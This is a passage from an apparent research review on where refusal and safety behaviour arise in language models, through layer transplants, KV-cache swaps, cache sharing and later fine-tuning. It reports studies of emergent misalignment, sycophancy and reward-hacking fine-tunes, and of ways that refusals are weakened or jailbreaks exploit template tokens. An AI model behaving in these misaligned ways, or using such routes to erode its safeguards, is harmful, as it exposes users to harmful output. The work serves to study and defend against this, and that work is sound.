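Counting refusals can create an interaction where the underlying scores have none. Suppose a model refuses once its refusal score reaches 2, and that the early change adds 1 to the score and the late change adds 1.5, whichever model they are in. The effects on the score simply add, but neither change alone produces a refusal and both together do, so the count shows a perfect interaction. This may matter a lot for the harmless requests, where RealSafe's early half refuses 4 and its late half refuses 7, which gives a C of 89 if the intact models again stand at 0 and 100. RealSafe probably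 refuses many of these requests only narrowly, so reverting either half is enough to change the answer. The high C therefore doesn't show that wrongful refusals depend on early layers in some way that justified refusals do not.

The two halves also do not quite make up the full model. Zong and colleagues describe copying the attention and MLP matrices, which leaves out the token embeddings, the normalisation weights and the output matrix. If safety training changed those as well, part of C reflects those changes rather than cooperation between early and late layers. A hybrid that answers incoherently, or safely but without an explicit refusal, is counted as failing to refuse, so part of C could also reflect general damage from combining two models.

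The Llama starting model is also unclear. Zong and colleagues list it as Llama-3.1-8B, but they describe the aligned model as a fine-tune of the Instruct version. If the list is correct, the transplanted halves contain all of Meta's instruction tuning as well as the safety fine-tuning, and the near-total dependence in that pair might have little to do with safety.

Repeating the test with refusal margins, on requests chosen without looking at either model's answers, would remove the first three problems. Zong and colleagues already have the hybrids needed for this.

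### Stitched models and two kinds of judgment

Transplants at half depth can't show how the answer changes as the cut moves. In the experiments on judging authorship and negated statements, Laubrock moved the cut in small steps. These experiments used OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, two 32-layer models whose developers have released both the base and SFT versions. The authorship texts were in German, and a typical negated statement was "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

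Laubrock scored the answers with d′, which measures how well the model's preference for one answer separates the two groups of texts or statements. It is zero at chance and negative if the model tends to rank the groups the wrong way round. SFT made the authorship judgments worse and the negation judgments much better. This table gives d′ for Apertus when the network switches from one version to the other after the stated layer. The authorship scores are for textbook summaries.

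| Task and cut | Base model | SFT model | Base layers below, SFT layers above | SFT layers below, base layers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, after layer 8 | +0.43 | −0.04 | +0.59 | −0.50 |
| Negation, after layer 8 | −0.87 | +4.15 | +4.15 | +1.21 |
| Negation, after layer 12 | −0.87 | +4.15 | +1.33 | +4.15 |

The first eight layers determine how well the model judges authorship. A hybrid with the base model's first eight layers and the SFT model's remaining 24 does as well as the base model. The reverse hybrid, with SFT layers at the bottom and base layers above, shows the loss in performance. Similarly, in OLMo 2, using the SFT model's first six layers was enough to lower d′ from −0.12 to −0.48, about the SFT model's own level.

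In Apertus, the SFT layers above layer 8 improve the judgment, raising d′ by 0.16 on the base state and by 0.46 on the SFT state. Post-training still harms the judgment overall, so the harm must come from layer 8 or below. Comparing only the intact models would show the harm but not where it arises.

The repair of negation happens further up. The Apertus hybrid judged as well as the SFT model when its first eight layers came from the base model. Using the first 12 base layers removed most of the repair, and using the first 16 removed all of it (−0.94). OLMo 2 also kept the repair with the first eight base layers and lost it with the first 16. The repair therefore depends mostly on the weights in layers 9 to 16.

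These figures also show that whether the late change counts as "portable" depends heavily on the cut. In Apertus, when the cut is after layer 8, the late change is fully portable, because the SFT layers above the cut repair the base model completely. When the cut is after layer 16, the late change has no useful effect on the base state. The repair doesn't need this late change, because the first 12 SFT layers achieve it with base layers above them. Reporting Δ_B without Δ_D is therefore risky, since the lack of effect could be mistaken for state-dependence.

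C is negative at both negation cuts in the table (about −2.1 and −2.2), probably because the early and late changes partly duplicate each other, as they may in Zhou's Llama fine-tunes. The test's 300 pairs of statements also cap the score at 4.15, which exaggerates the overlap.

Some hybrids fell outside the range of their parent models. In Apertus, a hybrid with eight SFT layers under base layers was much worse at judging authorship than the SFT model, and it gave the two answer words a combined probability of only 0.39, against 0.68 for the base model and 0.83 for the SFT model. A hybrid with one SFT layer at the bottom scored +0.73, better than either parent. Laubrock therefore claims only that the early weights are sufficient to carry the difference into another network, which doesn't prove that the difference arises in those weights in normal use.

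As a control, Laubrock had stitched versions of the same models judge statements about miscellaneous facts, a task SFT had hardly affected. The hybrids' results stayed within or very near the range of their parents', so stitching doesn't damage judgment in general. But the models were good at this task, while their authorship judgments were close to chance, and a small disturbance can reorder the texts when judgments are that weak. Laubrock concedes that a fairer control would have been a task that the models did equally poorly and that SFT hadn't changed.

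The finding that the authorship loss arises in the early layers also held only partly on a second set of texts, short chat messages. Using the base model's bottom eight layers again restored Apertus's original performance, but using the SFT model's bottom eight no longer produced the loss, which now required 16. Authorship may therefore involve the lower half of the network more broadly. On a third task, spotting fake hotel reviews, Qwen3 8B's improvement built up gradually over layers 2 to 18, but the changes were small and the results for Gemma 3 4B were inconsistent.

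The negation result is the stronger of the two because the effect is large and occurs at the same depth in both models. It is good evidence that post-training can improve a behaviour through the middle of the network while the original late layers still process the result correctly. However, deciding whether a statement is true is very different from deciding whether to help someone. Laubrock's tests also take the answer from the probabilities of two words, whereas a refusal has to be sustained over a whole reply.

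### Large changes and important changes

These results seem to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that weight changes grow with depth in supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock points out this contrast and traces the expectation that fine-tuning changes the upper layers to 2020 work on the BERT language model. Both findings can be correct, since the largest weight changes need not be the most important.

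The clearest example comes from models that write programs. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on competitive programming problems. Some runs rewarded a program for passing tests with small inputs, and others required it to pass every test. The lenient reward produced more programs that were too slow for large inputs. The strict reward reduced these failures but led to more wrong answers on hard problems, so the share of problems solved was nearly unchanged. Runs in a given setting all started from the same SFT model, so they differed mainly in the reward.

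Zheng and colleagues compared the weights of the resulting models and found that the squared differences were spread almost evenly over most layers. But swapping only the middle half of the layers reproduced the full shift in behaviour, rather than the roughly half that one would expect from the weight differences alone.

The result is limited as evidence about refusal. It compares two models after reinforcement learning, not a base model with its descendant, and the swap covers half the network, so it locates the shift only roughly. The swap also shows that the middle layers are sufficient for the shift, but other layers may also contribute. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with using weight change to locate behaviour.

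How far a weight moves in training depends on the size of its gradients, how the optimiser rescales them, and whether successive updates point the same way or cancel out. One layer can receive large, consistent updates that mostly adjust style or format, while another changes only slightly but in a direction that every later layer amplifies. Weight changes could therefore grow with depth partly because of how gradients are distributed across the network. Layer-limited training tests more directly where learning is useful, and its results mostly favoured the middle layers.

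Differences between hidden states can mislead in the same way. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Most versions also included about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI wrote a news text. Sensitivity (d′) on separate newspaper texts was 2.18 when these judgments were correctly labelled, but −0.06 when the labels were random or the model was trained on the conversations alone.

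Laubrock then trained probes for authorship in the base model and applied them to the fine-tuned models, and vice versa. At the position where the answer forms, the probes transferred less well in layers closer to the output. In the top third of the network, the loss for newspaper texts was 0.22 after training on the conversations alone, 2.09 after training with correct labels and 0.86 after training with random labels. Training with random labels therefore changed the late-layer states considerably without improving the judgment at all. A researcher who measured only the states might well have assumed that this change mattered for the answers.

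Deleting parts of a safety-trained model shows which parts it needs in order to refuse. It doesn't show which parts safety training changed, because deleting a part that pretraining built would damage refusal too. Zong and colleagues cite two such experiments from 2024. Wei Zhao and colleagues pruned layers to find "safety layers", then edited these layers to defend against jailbreaks. Boyi Wei and colleagues found that the regions critical for safety made up about 3% of the parameters.

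Replacing the same layers with their earlier versions is a better test of what training changed, because it removes only what safety training added and leaves the pretrained computation in place. If refusals survive this replacement but not deletion, the model relies on computation those layers inherited from before safety training. If refusals fail in both cases, they depend on the safety-trained weights in those layers. Zong and colleagues made this kind of replacement when they transplanted half the network, and RealSafe lost more than half of its refusals when either half was reverted. They transplanted single blocks only into the starting model, so those results don't show how many refusals RealSafe would lose if layers 8–11 alone were reverted.

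## Locating learned behaviour by position: swapping stored prompt states

Token positions, like layers, divide a model's computation into earlier and later parts. A model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply, and post-training can affect either stage. A fine-tuned model might represent a learned behaviour in its states for the prompt, which it can use when generating every later token, or it might process the prompt much as it did before fine-tuning and produce the behaviour only while writing.

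Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by swapping the KV cache, because in a standard transformer it is the only route by which information passes from earlier positions to later ones. One model processes the prompt, and a second model generates the reply using the first model's cache. If the reply shows a behaviour that only the first model learned, that behaviour must have come from the stored prompt states.

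### Exchanging caches in both directions

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, exchanged caches between models and their own LoRA fine-tunes. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call these the base models, but all three had already been through instruction tuning, so "original model" is a safer name here. They fine-tuned each one separately on 12 narrow tasks, in three groups:

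- Conventions: answering in German, writing without capital letters, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when the prompt asks only for a final number.
- Dispositions: agreeing with false claims, and three versions of emergent misalignment.
- Capabilities: extracting shipping records in a house format (JSON), parsing sentences into trees of intents, and transcribing Georgian and Hungarian words into phonetic symbols.

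Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code (recounted in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Loos and Eberle induced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects.

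The swaps had three levels of coverage. At the lowest, the writing model received the other model's cached keys and values for every prompt token except the last, which it processed itself. At the middle level, it also received those for the last token, but still chose the first word of the reply. At the highest, the other model also supplied the keys and values for each word of the reply after the writing model had chosen it. Each reported rate is based on 860 to 3,000 sampled replies.

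### What moves with the cache

The original models generally adopted the conventions when given a fine-tune's cache. The weakest case was lowercase writing on Qwen2.5, which levelled off at about 48%. The dispositions also transferred substantially, if the swap included the last prompt token. On Qwen2.5, the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, and the original model never did. When given the fine-tune's cache at the highest coverage, the original model did so 4.8% of the time. The capabilities mostly did not transfer, apart from some of the phonetic transcription.

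The reverse exchange had nearly the opposite effect. Fine-tunes that generated replies from the original model's cache lost most of their conventions and dispositions but kept most of their skills. Performance on JSON extraction and sentence parsing did fall at the highest level. At that level, 17–41% of parsing replies collapsed into repetition, so the parsing loss partly reflects a breakdown of the hybrid. Replies elsewhere mostly stayed coherent.

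Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours into four groups using two criteria. The fine-tuned model's cache is sufficient if it produces the behaviour in the original model, and the fine-tuned model relies on its cache if it loses the behaviour without it. The table below lists the four groups and adds the sign of the interaction C from Zhou's four-cell test. In this version of the test, the cache takes the place of the early state, and the weights that generate the reply take the place of the late layers.

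| Fine-tune's cache, original weights | Original cache, fine-tuned weights | Behaviours | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour disappears | German, lowercase, blanket refusal, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models), misalignment, sycophancy | Near zero |
| Behaviour appears | Behaviour remains | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) | Negative |
| Behaviour absent | Behaviour disappears | Misalignment on Qwen models, if the last prompt token is left out | Positive |
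| Behaviour absent | Behaviour remains | JSON, sentence parsing, phonetic transcription | Near zero |

Most behaviours fall in the top row, where the cache produces nearly all of the behaviour, or the bottom row, where the weights do. C is near zero in both. These groups are rough, though. For medical misalignment on Qwen2.5, the cache alone gives 4.8% misaligned answers, the fine-tuned weights alone give roughly none, and the two together give 7.2%, so about a third of the misaligned answers seem to need both.

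Percentages this small depend on which questions are asked. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially shifts the measured rate on Qwen2.5 models. The comparison between 4.8% and 7.2% is more trustworthy than either figure alone, since both come from the same questions.

Loos and Eberle suggest that LoRA may write something like a steering signal into the prompt states, which activates a behaviour that the original model can already express. This fits the division between the groups. An instruction in the prompt can produce all four conventions without any training, whereas the shipping format appears only in the training data, so the original model could not have learned it. Loos and Eberle also cite work in which caches optimised for the purpose match fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, so a cache can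 hold a skill, and their own result concerns what ordinary fine-tuning writes there.

The exchange shows that an instruction-tuned model can write refusals with its original late layers if the prompt states come from a model trained to refuse. But these models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so the fine-tune only had to make them refuse indiscriminately. A model with only pretraining might need more than swapped prompt states to write refusals.

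### Stronger training reduces the reliance on the cache

The main experiments use LoRA with a low learning rate (0.00001), and whether the fine-tune loses its learned behaviour when given the original model's cache depends on that rate. Loos and Eberle varied the rate for Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to answer in German, swapping the cached states of every prompt token except the last. The fine-tune's cache made the original model answer in German 78–97% of the time at every LoRA learning rate in this series. With only the original cache, the fine-tune stopped answering in German at the default rate, but still used German in 64% of replies at ten times that rate and 86% at twenty times. Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to refuse every request still refused in all replies with the original cache at ten times the default rate.

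Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, reached the same point sooner. At the default learning rate, 60–62% of the fine-tuned model's replies stayed German when it used the original model's cache. At three times that rate, 97% did, while the original model replied in German only 21% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. So under strong enough training, the behaviour first becomes available from either the cache or the weights alone, and then moves largely into the weights.

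The results for misalignment were different. When Loos and Eberle trained all the weights, the fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 5–8% of the time. The rate was at most 1% when the original model used the fine-tune's prompt cache, and at most 2% when the fine-tune used the original model's cache. The fine-tune's cache and weights each produced little misalignment without the other, which is the positional version of a state-dependent change.

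Developers of released chat models usually update all the weights, over several stages and on far more data than the few thousand examples used here. Their models may therefore rely less on prompt states than these LoRA fine-tunes do, so the top row of the table may not describe ordinary safety training.

### The tokens that matter most

To find out which parts of the prompt carry the change, Loos and Eberle extended the exchanged cache one token at a time. After the first k tokens, they measured how far the writing model's next-token probabilities were from those of the original model (D_B) and from those of the fine-tune (D_F), and combined the two distances into a score:

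s(k) = D_B(k) / (D_F(k) + D_B(k))

A score of 0 means the hybrid predicts like the original model, and 1 means it predicts like the fine-tune. A hybrid that drifted away from both would also get an intermediate score, so the curve is only a proxy for behaviour.

The score rose in jumps, mostly in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) and the chat template (the fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends). On Qwen2.5, several behaviours moved sharply towards those of the fine-tuned model at the model's own name in the system prompt and the comma after it. The user's request added little, but the template tokens after it added a further shift, which was large for the dispositions, especially at the last token before the reply.

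Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt, and almost the entire shift for conventions and dispositions came in the nine template tokens at the end. When the original model received the fine-tune's cache up to the end of the user's request, the score was only 0.02–0.17. However, the exchange replaces something slightly different in this model, because 24 of its 32 attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for each token.

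All of these influential tokens are identical in every training example. Loos and Eberle infer that fine-tuning can write a behaviour into the few positions that never change. That works well for a behaviour that should always occur, such as using German. Real refusal has to depend on the request, and a system prompt comes before the request, so its states can't contain information about whether the request is harmful. They could make the model more cautious in general, but a decision about a particular request has to form at the request or after it. The template tokens that follow the request are the first fixed positions where that decision can form.

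Safety research had already pointed to those positions. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that a range of aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region, between the instruction and the reply, when they make safety decisions. The paper links this reliance to the models' weakness against jailbreaks and reports that detaching the safety mechanisms from the template is a promising defence. Arditi and colleagues also took their refusal direction from template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header, which marks the start of the model's turn, partway through replies. ("Depth" in the title means the length of the reply so far.) As a reply went on, the states at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly, while those at the last ordinary token became harder to separate.

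These three studies worked within aligned models, so they don't show how much of the template's role comes from post-training. Most of it probably does, because chat markers mean little in ordinary pretraining text, and a model that has seen few of them wouldn't have learned to collect a safety judgment there. Loos and Eberle cite more direct evidence from Minder and colleagues (2025), who kept a chat model's activations at the template tokens and used the base model's at all other positions. This hybrid recovered much of the chat model's output distribution.

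If refusal depends on states that post-training builds at the template tokens, a base model's state at those tokens will contain little that the late layers can use. Refusal would then be more state-dependent in normal use than Zhou's four-cell test can show, because the test's prompts omit the chat markers.

### Emergent misalignment carried by prompt states

The same positions could explain why narrow training has broad effects. In *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment reaches unrelated questions through the KV cache. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice sees the same template tokens before every question, medical or not, so any change training makes to the cached states of those tokens will also affect questions about history or cooking.

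Loos and Eberle describe the main test. Zhao and colleagues replaced the cached keys and values of misaligned fine-tunes with the original model's at every position before the user's question, and the fine-tunes went back to giving aligned answers. The same swap made a model trained to answer tersely write long answers again, so the dependence on earlier positions isn't specific to misalignment. Adding a training penalty that kept the keys and values at template positions close to the original model's also reduced the unwanted spread of the learned behaviour. The penalty gives stronger evidence than the swap because it changes what the model learns without putting the model in an artificial mixed state.

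The two cache studies still locate the effect at somewhat different positions. Zhao and colleagues restored alignment by changing only the positions before the question, whereas Loos and Eberle found large shifts for the dispositions in the template tokens after the question. Both findings could be true, because the states after the question also depend on the states before it.

How widely a behaviour spreads seems to depend on which of these positions it uses. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, including reward hacking and a habit of mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. The behaviour tended to spread to other prompts if the training system prompt put the model in a state close to its default. Distance from the default correlated with narrowness of the learned behaviour at 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59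 for Llama-3.1-8B. In patching tests on two of the behaviours, the narrow ones depended more on the states at the system prompt, and the ones that spread depended more on those at the assistant header, which is the same in every conversation.

Safety training should make refusal spread across system prompts, because a refusal habit tied to one prompt would fail when a developer used another. The persona experiments suggest that refusal would generalise best if training stored it at the assistant header, but this would also concentrate it in the region that Leong and colleagues found vulnerable.

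### Refusals lost when models share a cache

Companies increasingly run several specialised models on the same long text, and they can save money by sharing a cache between models instead of recomputing it for each one. *DroidSpeak*, a system for running language models, lets one model reuse another's cache if the two share an architecture. If a safety-tuned model relies on its own prompt states to refuse, reusing another model's cache could weaken its refusals without any change to its weights.

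Lin, Liu and colleagues tested this in *To Cache or Not to Cache* (2026). According to Loos and Eberle, most of the instruction-tuned models became more harmful when given the cache of the corresponding base model. The reused values mattered more than the reused keys. This test is more relevant to safety fine-tuning than the LoRA experiments because it uses base models and released instruction-tuned ones. The result suggests that many released models rely on altered prompt states for part of their safety, even after much heavier training than Loos and Eberle used.

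Tests of shared caches can easily miss the problem because most of them measure accuracy on tasks such as question answering and mathematics. Of the groups Loos and Eberle tested, skills depended least on the cache. They cite one result in which LoRA adapters for those two tasks lost only a few points on a shared cache. A company that checked only accuracy might conclude that sharing was safe.

DroidSpeak limits the mismatch by recomputing the cache for a few layers. This recovers accuracy, but recomputing the same layers might not recover refusals. *ICaRus* avoids the mismatch entirely by freezing the part of the network that writes the cache and fine-tuning only the part that reads it, so all the fine-tuned models share an identical cache. Safety training then couldn't change the prompt states, and it is an open question how well it would work under that restriction.

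The results on Qwen3.5 hint at a repair that needs less computation. When a fine-tuned model used the original model's cache up to the end of the user's request and then processed the last nine template tokens itself, its score stayed at 0.98–1.00 for conventions and dispositions. Recomputing nine tokens takes very little computation. But these fine-tuned models had learned simple habits, and Qwen2.5 and Llama also stored part of theirs in the system prompt, so someone would need to test the repair on actual refusals of harmful requests.

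Refusal can also fail when a model keeps its own cache but stores it less precisely to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examined eleven instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Safety dropped sharply below a certain precision, which ranged from 6 bits per number in Qwen to 2 bits in Gemma. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal this drop. This confirms that refusal is sensitive to the details of the cache, though rounding affects the contributions of both pretraining and post-training.

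### Where position meets depth

A cache contains keys and values from every layer, so running a fine-tuned model on the original model's cache removes what both its early and late layers wrote at the cached positions. If the model then loses a behaviour, that behaviour could have come from a change in layer 5 or in layer 30. Swapping whole caches therefore can't show whether a late-layer change is portable.

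Zhou's test could be modified to combine the two divisions by giving the post-trained late layers the base model's state at the template tokens and the post-trained state everywhere else. If refusal fell nearly as far as it does when the base state is used at every position, the late layers would depend mainly on the post-trained state at those few tokens.

The persona experiments come closest to this so far. Zhao, Wu and colleagues replaced a fine-tune's states with the untrained model's at one layer at a time, either at the system prompt and user header or at the assistant header. The replacement weakened the behaviour most in the middle layers. Even with their new weights, the fine-tune's remaining layers evidently couldn't rebuild the whole behaviour from the untrained state, which looks like dependence on earlier altered computation. But a peak in the middle is partly to be expected,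 because many fine-tuned layers remain to rebuild the change after a very early replacement, and the following tokens have already drawn on the unreplaced states in lower layers before a very late one. Loos and Eberle also cite Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), who made similar replacements across the prompt of a misaligned model and found the largest benefit at earlier layers.

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026) studied updated models that reuse their predecessor's cache, mainly DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A layer's attention depends on its own stored keys and values and on the hidden state it receives from earlier layers, which also used the old cache. At the three layers examined, replacing the incoming hidden state changed the attention output more than replacing the layer's own cache did. A swapped cache may therefore affect the late layers largely through the early ones. But the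 experiments tested how well the models retrieved information, and refusal may depend on the cache differently.

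## What later fine-tuning does to safety behaviour

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally disturb a model's internal state, much as swapping layers or caches does. Developers often train a released chat model further on their own data, and its refusals tend to weaken even when that data contains nothing harmful. This is roughly what would happen if safety training made late-layer changes that depend on the state earlier layers produce. But there are several other explanations, most of which don't involve layers.

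### How much refusal a harmless fine-tune removes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's safety behaviour. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat for one pass over such data and then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5. Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, raised this rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Training on Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it to 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% for Llama-2. Deliberately harmful data raised the rate much more, with far fewer examples.

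Mixing safety examples into the new data helped only partly. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 21.8% with 250 safety examples added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000.

Newer models don't seem much more durable. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, fine-tuned several chat models on Dolly with LoRA and tested them on AdvBench. Harmful replies rose from 1.4% to 25.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 0% to 24.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0% to 21.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. (The paper calls this measure a rejection rate but treats lower values as better, so it evidently counts harmful replies.)

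The damage isn't universal, though. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models on three harmless tasks. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to as much as 23.4%, which it reached after fine-tuning on dialogue summarisation. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rate started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9%.

### Similarity between the safety data and the new data

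The content of the safety data may affect how long refusal lasts. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by building chat models from the Llama-2 base models, which let them control the safety training. They trained on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safe responses to harmful prompts. They chose these safety examples from a pool of about 7,700, taking those most similar to a later task, those least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity as the cosine between final-layer hidden states in a chat model without safety training.

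They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of dialogue summaries. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies. The "before" figures for the similar and dissimilar sets are averages, because these sets were selected separately for each later task.

| Model and safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 7B, all 7,700 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
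| 7B, 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 7B, 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 7B, 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 most similar | 16.7 | 52.8 | 80.3 |
| 13B, 5,000 random | 11.3 | 53.3 | 76.3 |
| 13B, 5,000 least similar | 10.3 | 48.7 | 70.0 |

Models trained on the least similar safety data ended up safest in all of these comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues report a benefit of up to 10.33 percentage points. In the 13B model, however, much of the gap existed before the later fine-tuning, when the two sets already differed by about 6 points on average. The 7B models started out nearly equal, and their gaps after fine-tuning were 5 points on Alpaca and 3 on SAMSum. Either gap could be chance on a few hundred prompts, so the main evidence is how often the direction repeats. Among the undefended models, the one exception occurred when the later data was deliberately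 harmful.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety data and later training data are similar, they activate the same internal pathways, so later training concentrates its updates on the weights that encode safety. They tested this by tracking how often the model gave harmful replies during training on harmful data. After 15 steps, the rate was 83.3% with the most similar safety data and 78.0% with the least similar. This fits their explanation, but they didn't track the weights or hidden states, so the result doesn't show whether the overlap matters in the early layers or the late ones.

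### Fragility fits both accounts

A state-dependent late change could explain this fragility, since drift in the early state could disable such a change without altering the late weights.

Later training can overwrite a late-layer safety change even if that change works with a range of early computations. It can also alter the early layers' output so much that the late-layer change no longer works with it. If safety training instead changed the early layers and not the late ones, overwriting the early weights would be enough to weaken refusal.

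The weakening of refusal after harmless fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that safety changes depend on earlier computation. For example, if such fine-tuning noticeably weakened 90% of state-dependent safety changes and 70% of portable ones (the numbers are invented), seeing refusal weaken would raise the probability of state-dependence from 50% to only about 56%.

It is more useful to ask what each explanation of the damage predicts:

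| Explanation | What later training damages | What should protect refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A few safety-critical weights | Those weights | Freezing them |
| Drift in the early state | The input to the late layers | Keeping or restoring the early layers |
| Safety concentrated in the first response tokens | The probabilities of the opening words | Holding those probabilities steady |
| A pull back towards pretraining | The fit to the smaller safety dataset | More safety data |

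More than one of these can be true of the same model.

### Critical weights and protected subspaces

Freezing the weights that matter for safety has had mixed results. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies, including one by Boyi Wei and colleagues, in which freezing such weights wasn't enough to keep a model safe. It also cites a study by Shen Li and colleagues in which freezing a group of "safety layers" did work. Freezing might fail if the frozen weights rely on a state that the other layers can still change, or if training finds a new route to compliance that bypasses the frozen weights.

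A more flexible defence protects certain directions in weight space instead of individual weights. It assumes that safety has its own limited set of directions, or subspace, which later training could avoid. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters.

They started with the weight change from alignment, Δ_A = W_aligned − W_base, and used singular value decomposition to rank its directions by size. If P projects onto the top directions, it splits any later weight update Δ_T into two parts:

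Δ_T = PΔ_T + (I − P)Δ_T

About the same share of the weight update lay inside the candidate safety subspace whether the training data was mathematics or harmful answers, and that share was no larger than for random directions. If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the weights mostly inside it and useful training mostly outside.

Keeping only the part of an update that lay along the top directions still produced more mathematical skill, or more harmful behaviour, than keeping an equally large part along random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions contribute to learning in general and amplify both equally.

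"Equally" looks too strong. In the aligned Llama-2 7B model, the top half of the directions produced 52% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for random choices. For mathematics, the shares were about 60% for the top half and 50% for random choices. The other models mostly show the same pattern, so the alignment directions may matter somewhat more for safety than for mathematics, though they clearly don't matter for safety alone.

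They also fine-tuned models on mathematics mixed with 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. As harmfulness fell, so did mathematical accuracy. Removing the top directions lowered accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

Perhaps safety has a subspace of its own somewhere else. To check, they measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates:

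overlap = ‖QᵀR‖² / min(k, m)

Here the k columns of Q and the m columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model, as it should have been if the two worked on the same safety directions in opposite ways. In the aligned models highlighted in the paper, useful and harmful training overlapped the most.

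The last test compared hidden states instead of weights. The states for two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the states for mathematics prompts.

This counts against protecting safety by shielding one subspace. If useful learning needs the same directions as refusal, blocking changes along them will limit learning of the new task, while allowing changes will leave refusal vulnerable. Repeating the weight tests layer by layer revealed no layer where useful learning and refusal had separate directions, and safety training with DPO gave the same pattern.

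But the results don't show that the model represents harmful and harmless requests alike. Two groups of hidden states can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, which a simple classifier can use to tell them apart. A refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found could exist inside a subspace that the model uses for all requests. Ponkshe and colleagues' overlap measure therefore doesn't support their conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable". Their own safety-tuned models are also a weak test, because the tuning had little effect. It lowered the harmfulness of Llama-2 7B from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Meta's aligned version scored 1.74.

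Defences based on subspaces can also do better in practice than these experiments suggest. Bach and colleagues tested SaLoRA, which keeps later updates away from directions associated with safety. After training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies 8.1% of the time with SaLoRA and 25.5% with ordinary LoRA. The two methods fitted the new data about equally well. Dolly is a harmless dataset, so this test was easier than the one Ponkshe and colleagues set, which required separating harmful lessons from useful ones in a single update.

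But in a test where the reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, models continued harmfully 69.3% of the time after training with SaLoRA, compared with 78.4% after ordinary LoRA and 47.4% before any later training. SaLoRA apparently preserved the ability to refuse at the start of a reply much better than the ability to recover partway through.

### Shallow in response tokens

Some researchers call safety training "shallow" because it mainly affects the opening words of a reply. This kind of depth refers to position in the reply and is separate from depth in layers. The model uses every layer to produce each word, so a change that affects only the first word could be in layer 5 or layer 30, and a change in the last layer could affect every word of a long reply.

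Qi, Panda and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of aligned models with those of their base models at each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Refusals also open in very regular ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests.

Those openings can largely determine whether a reply is harmful. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". The model had already learned from pretraining how to continue a refusal. Safety training could therefore succeed just by making the opening more likely, and later training could undo it by reversing that change.

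To test this, Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the later fine-tuning so that the first five tokens of a reply could move less. Their method multiplies the usual gradient at response token t by

w_t = 2σ(β_t [log p_aligned − log p_new])

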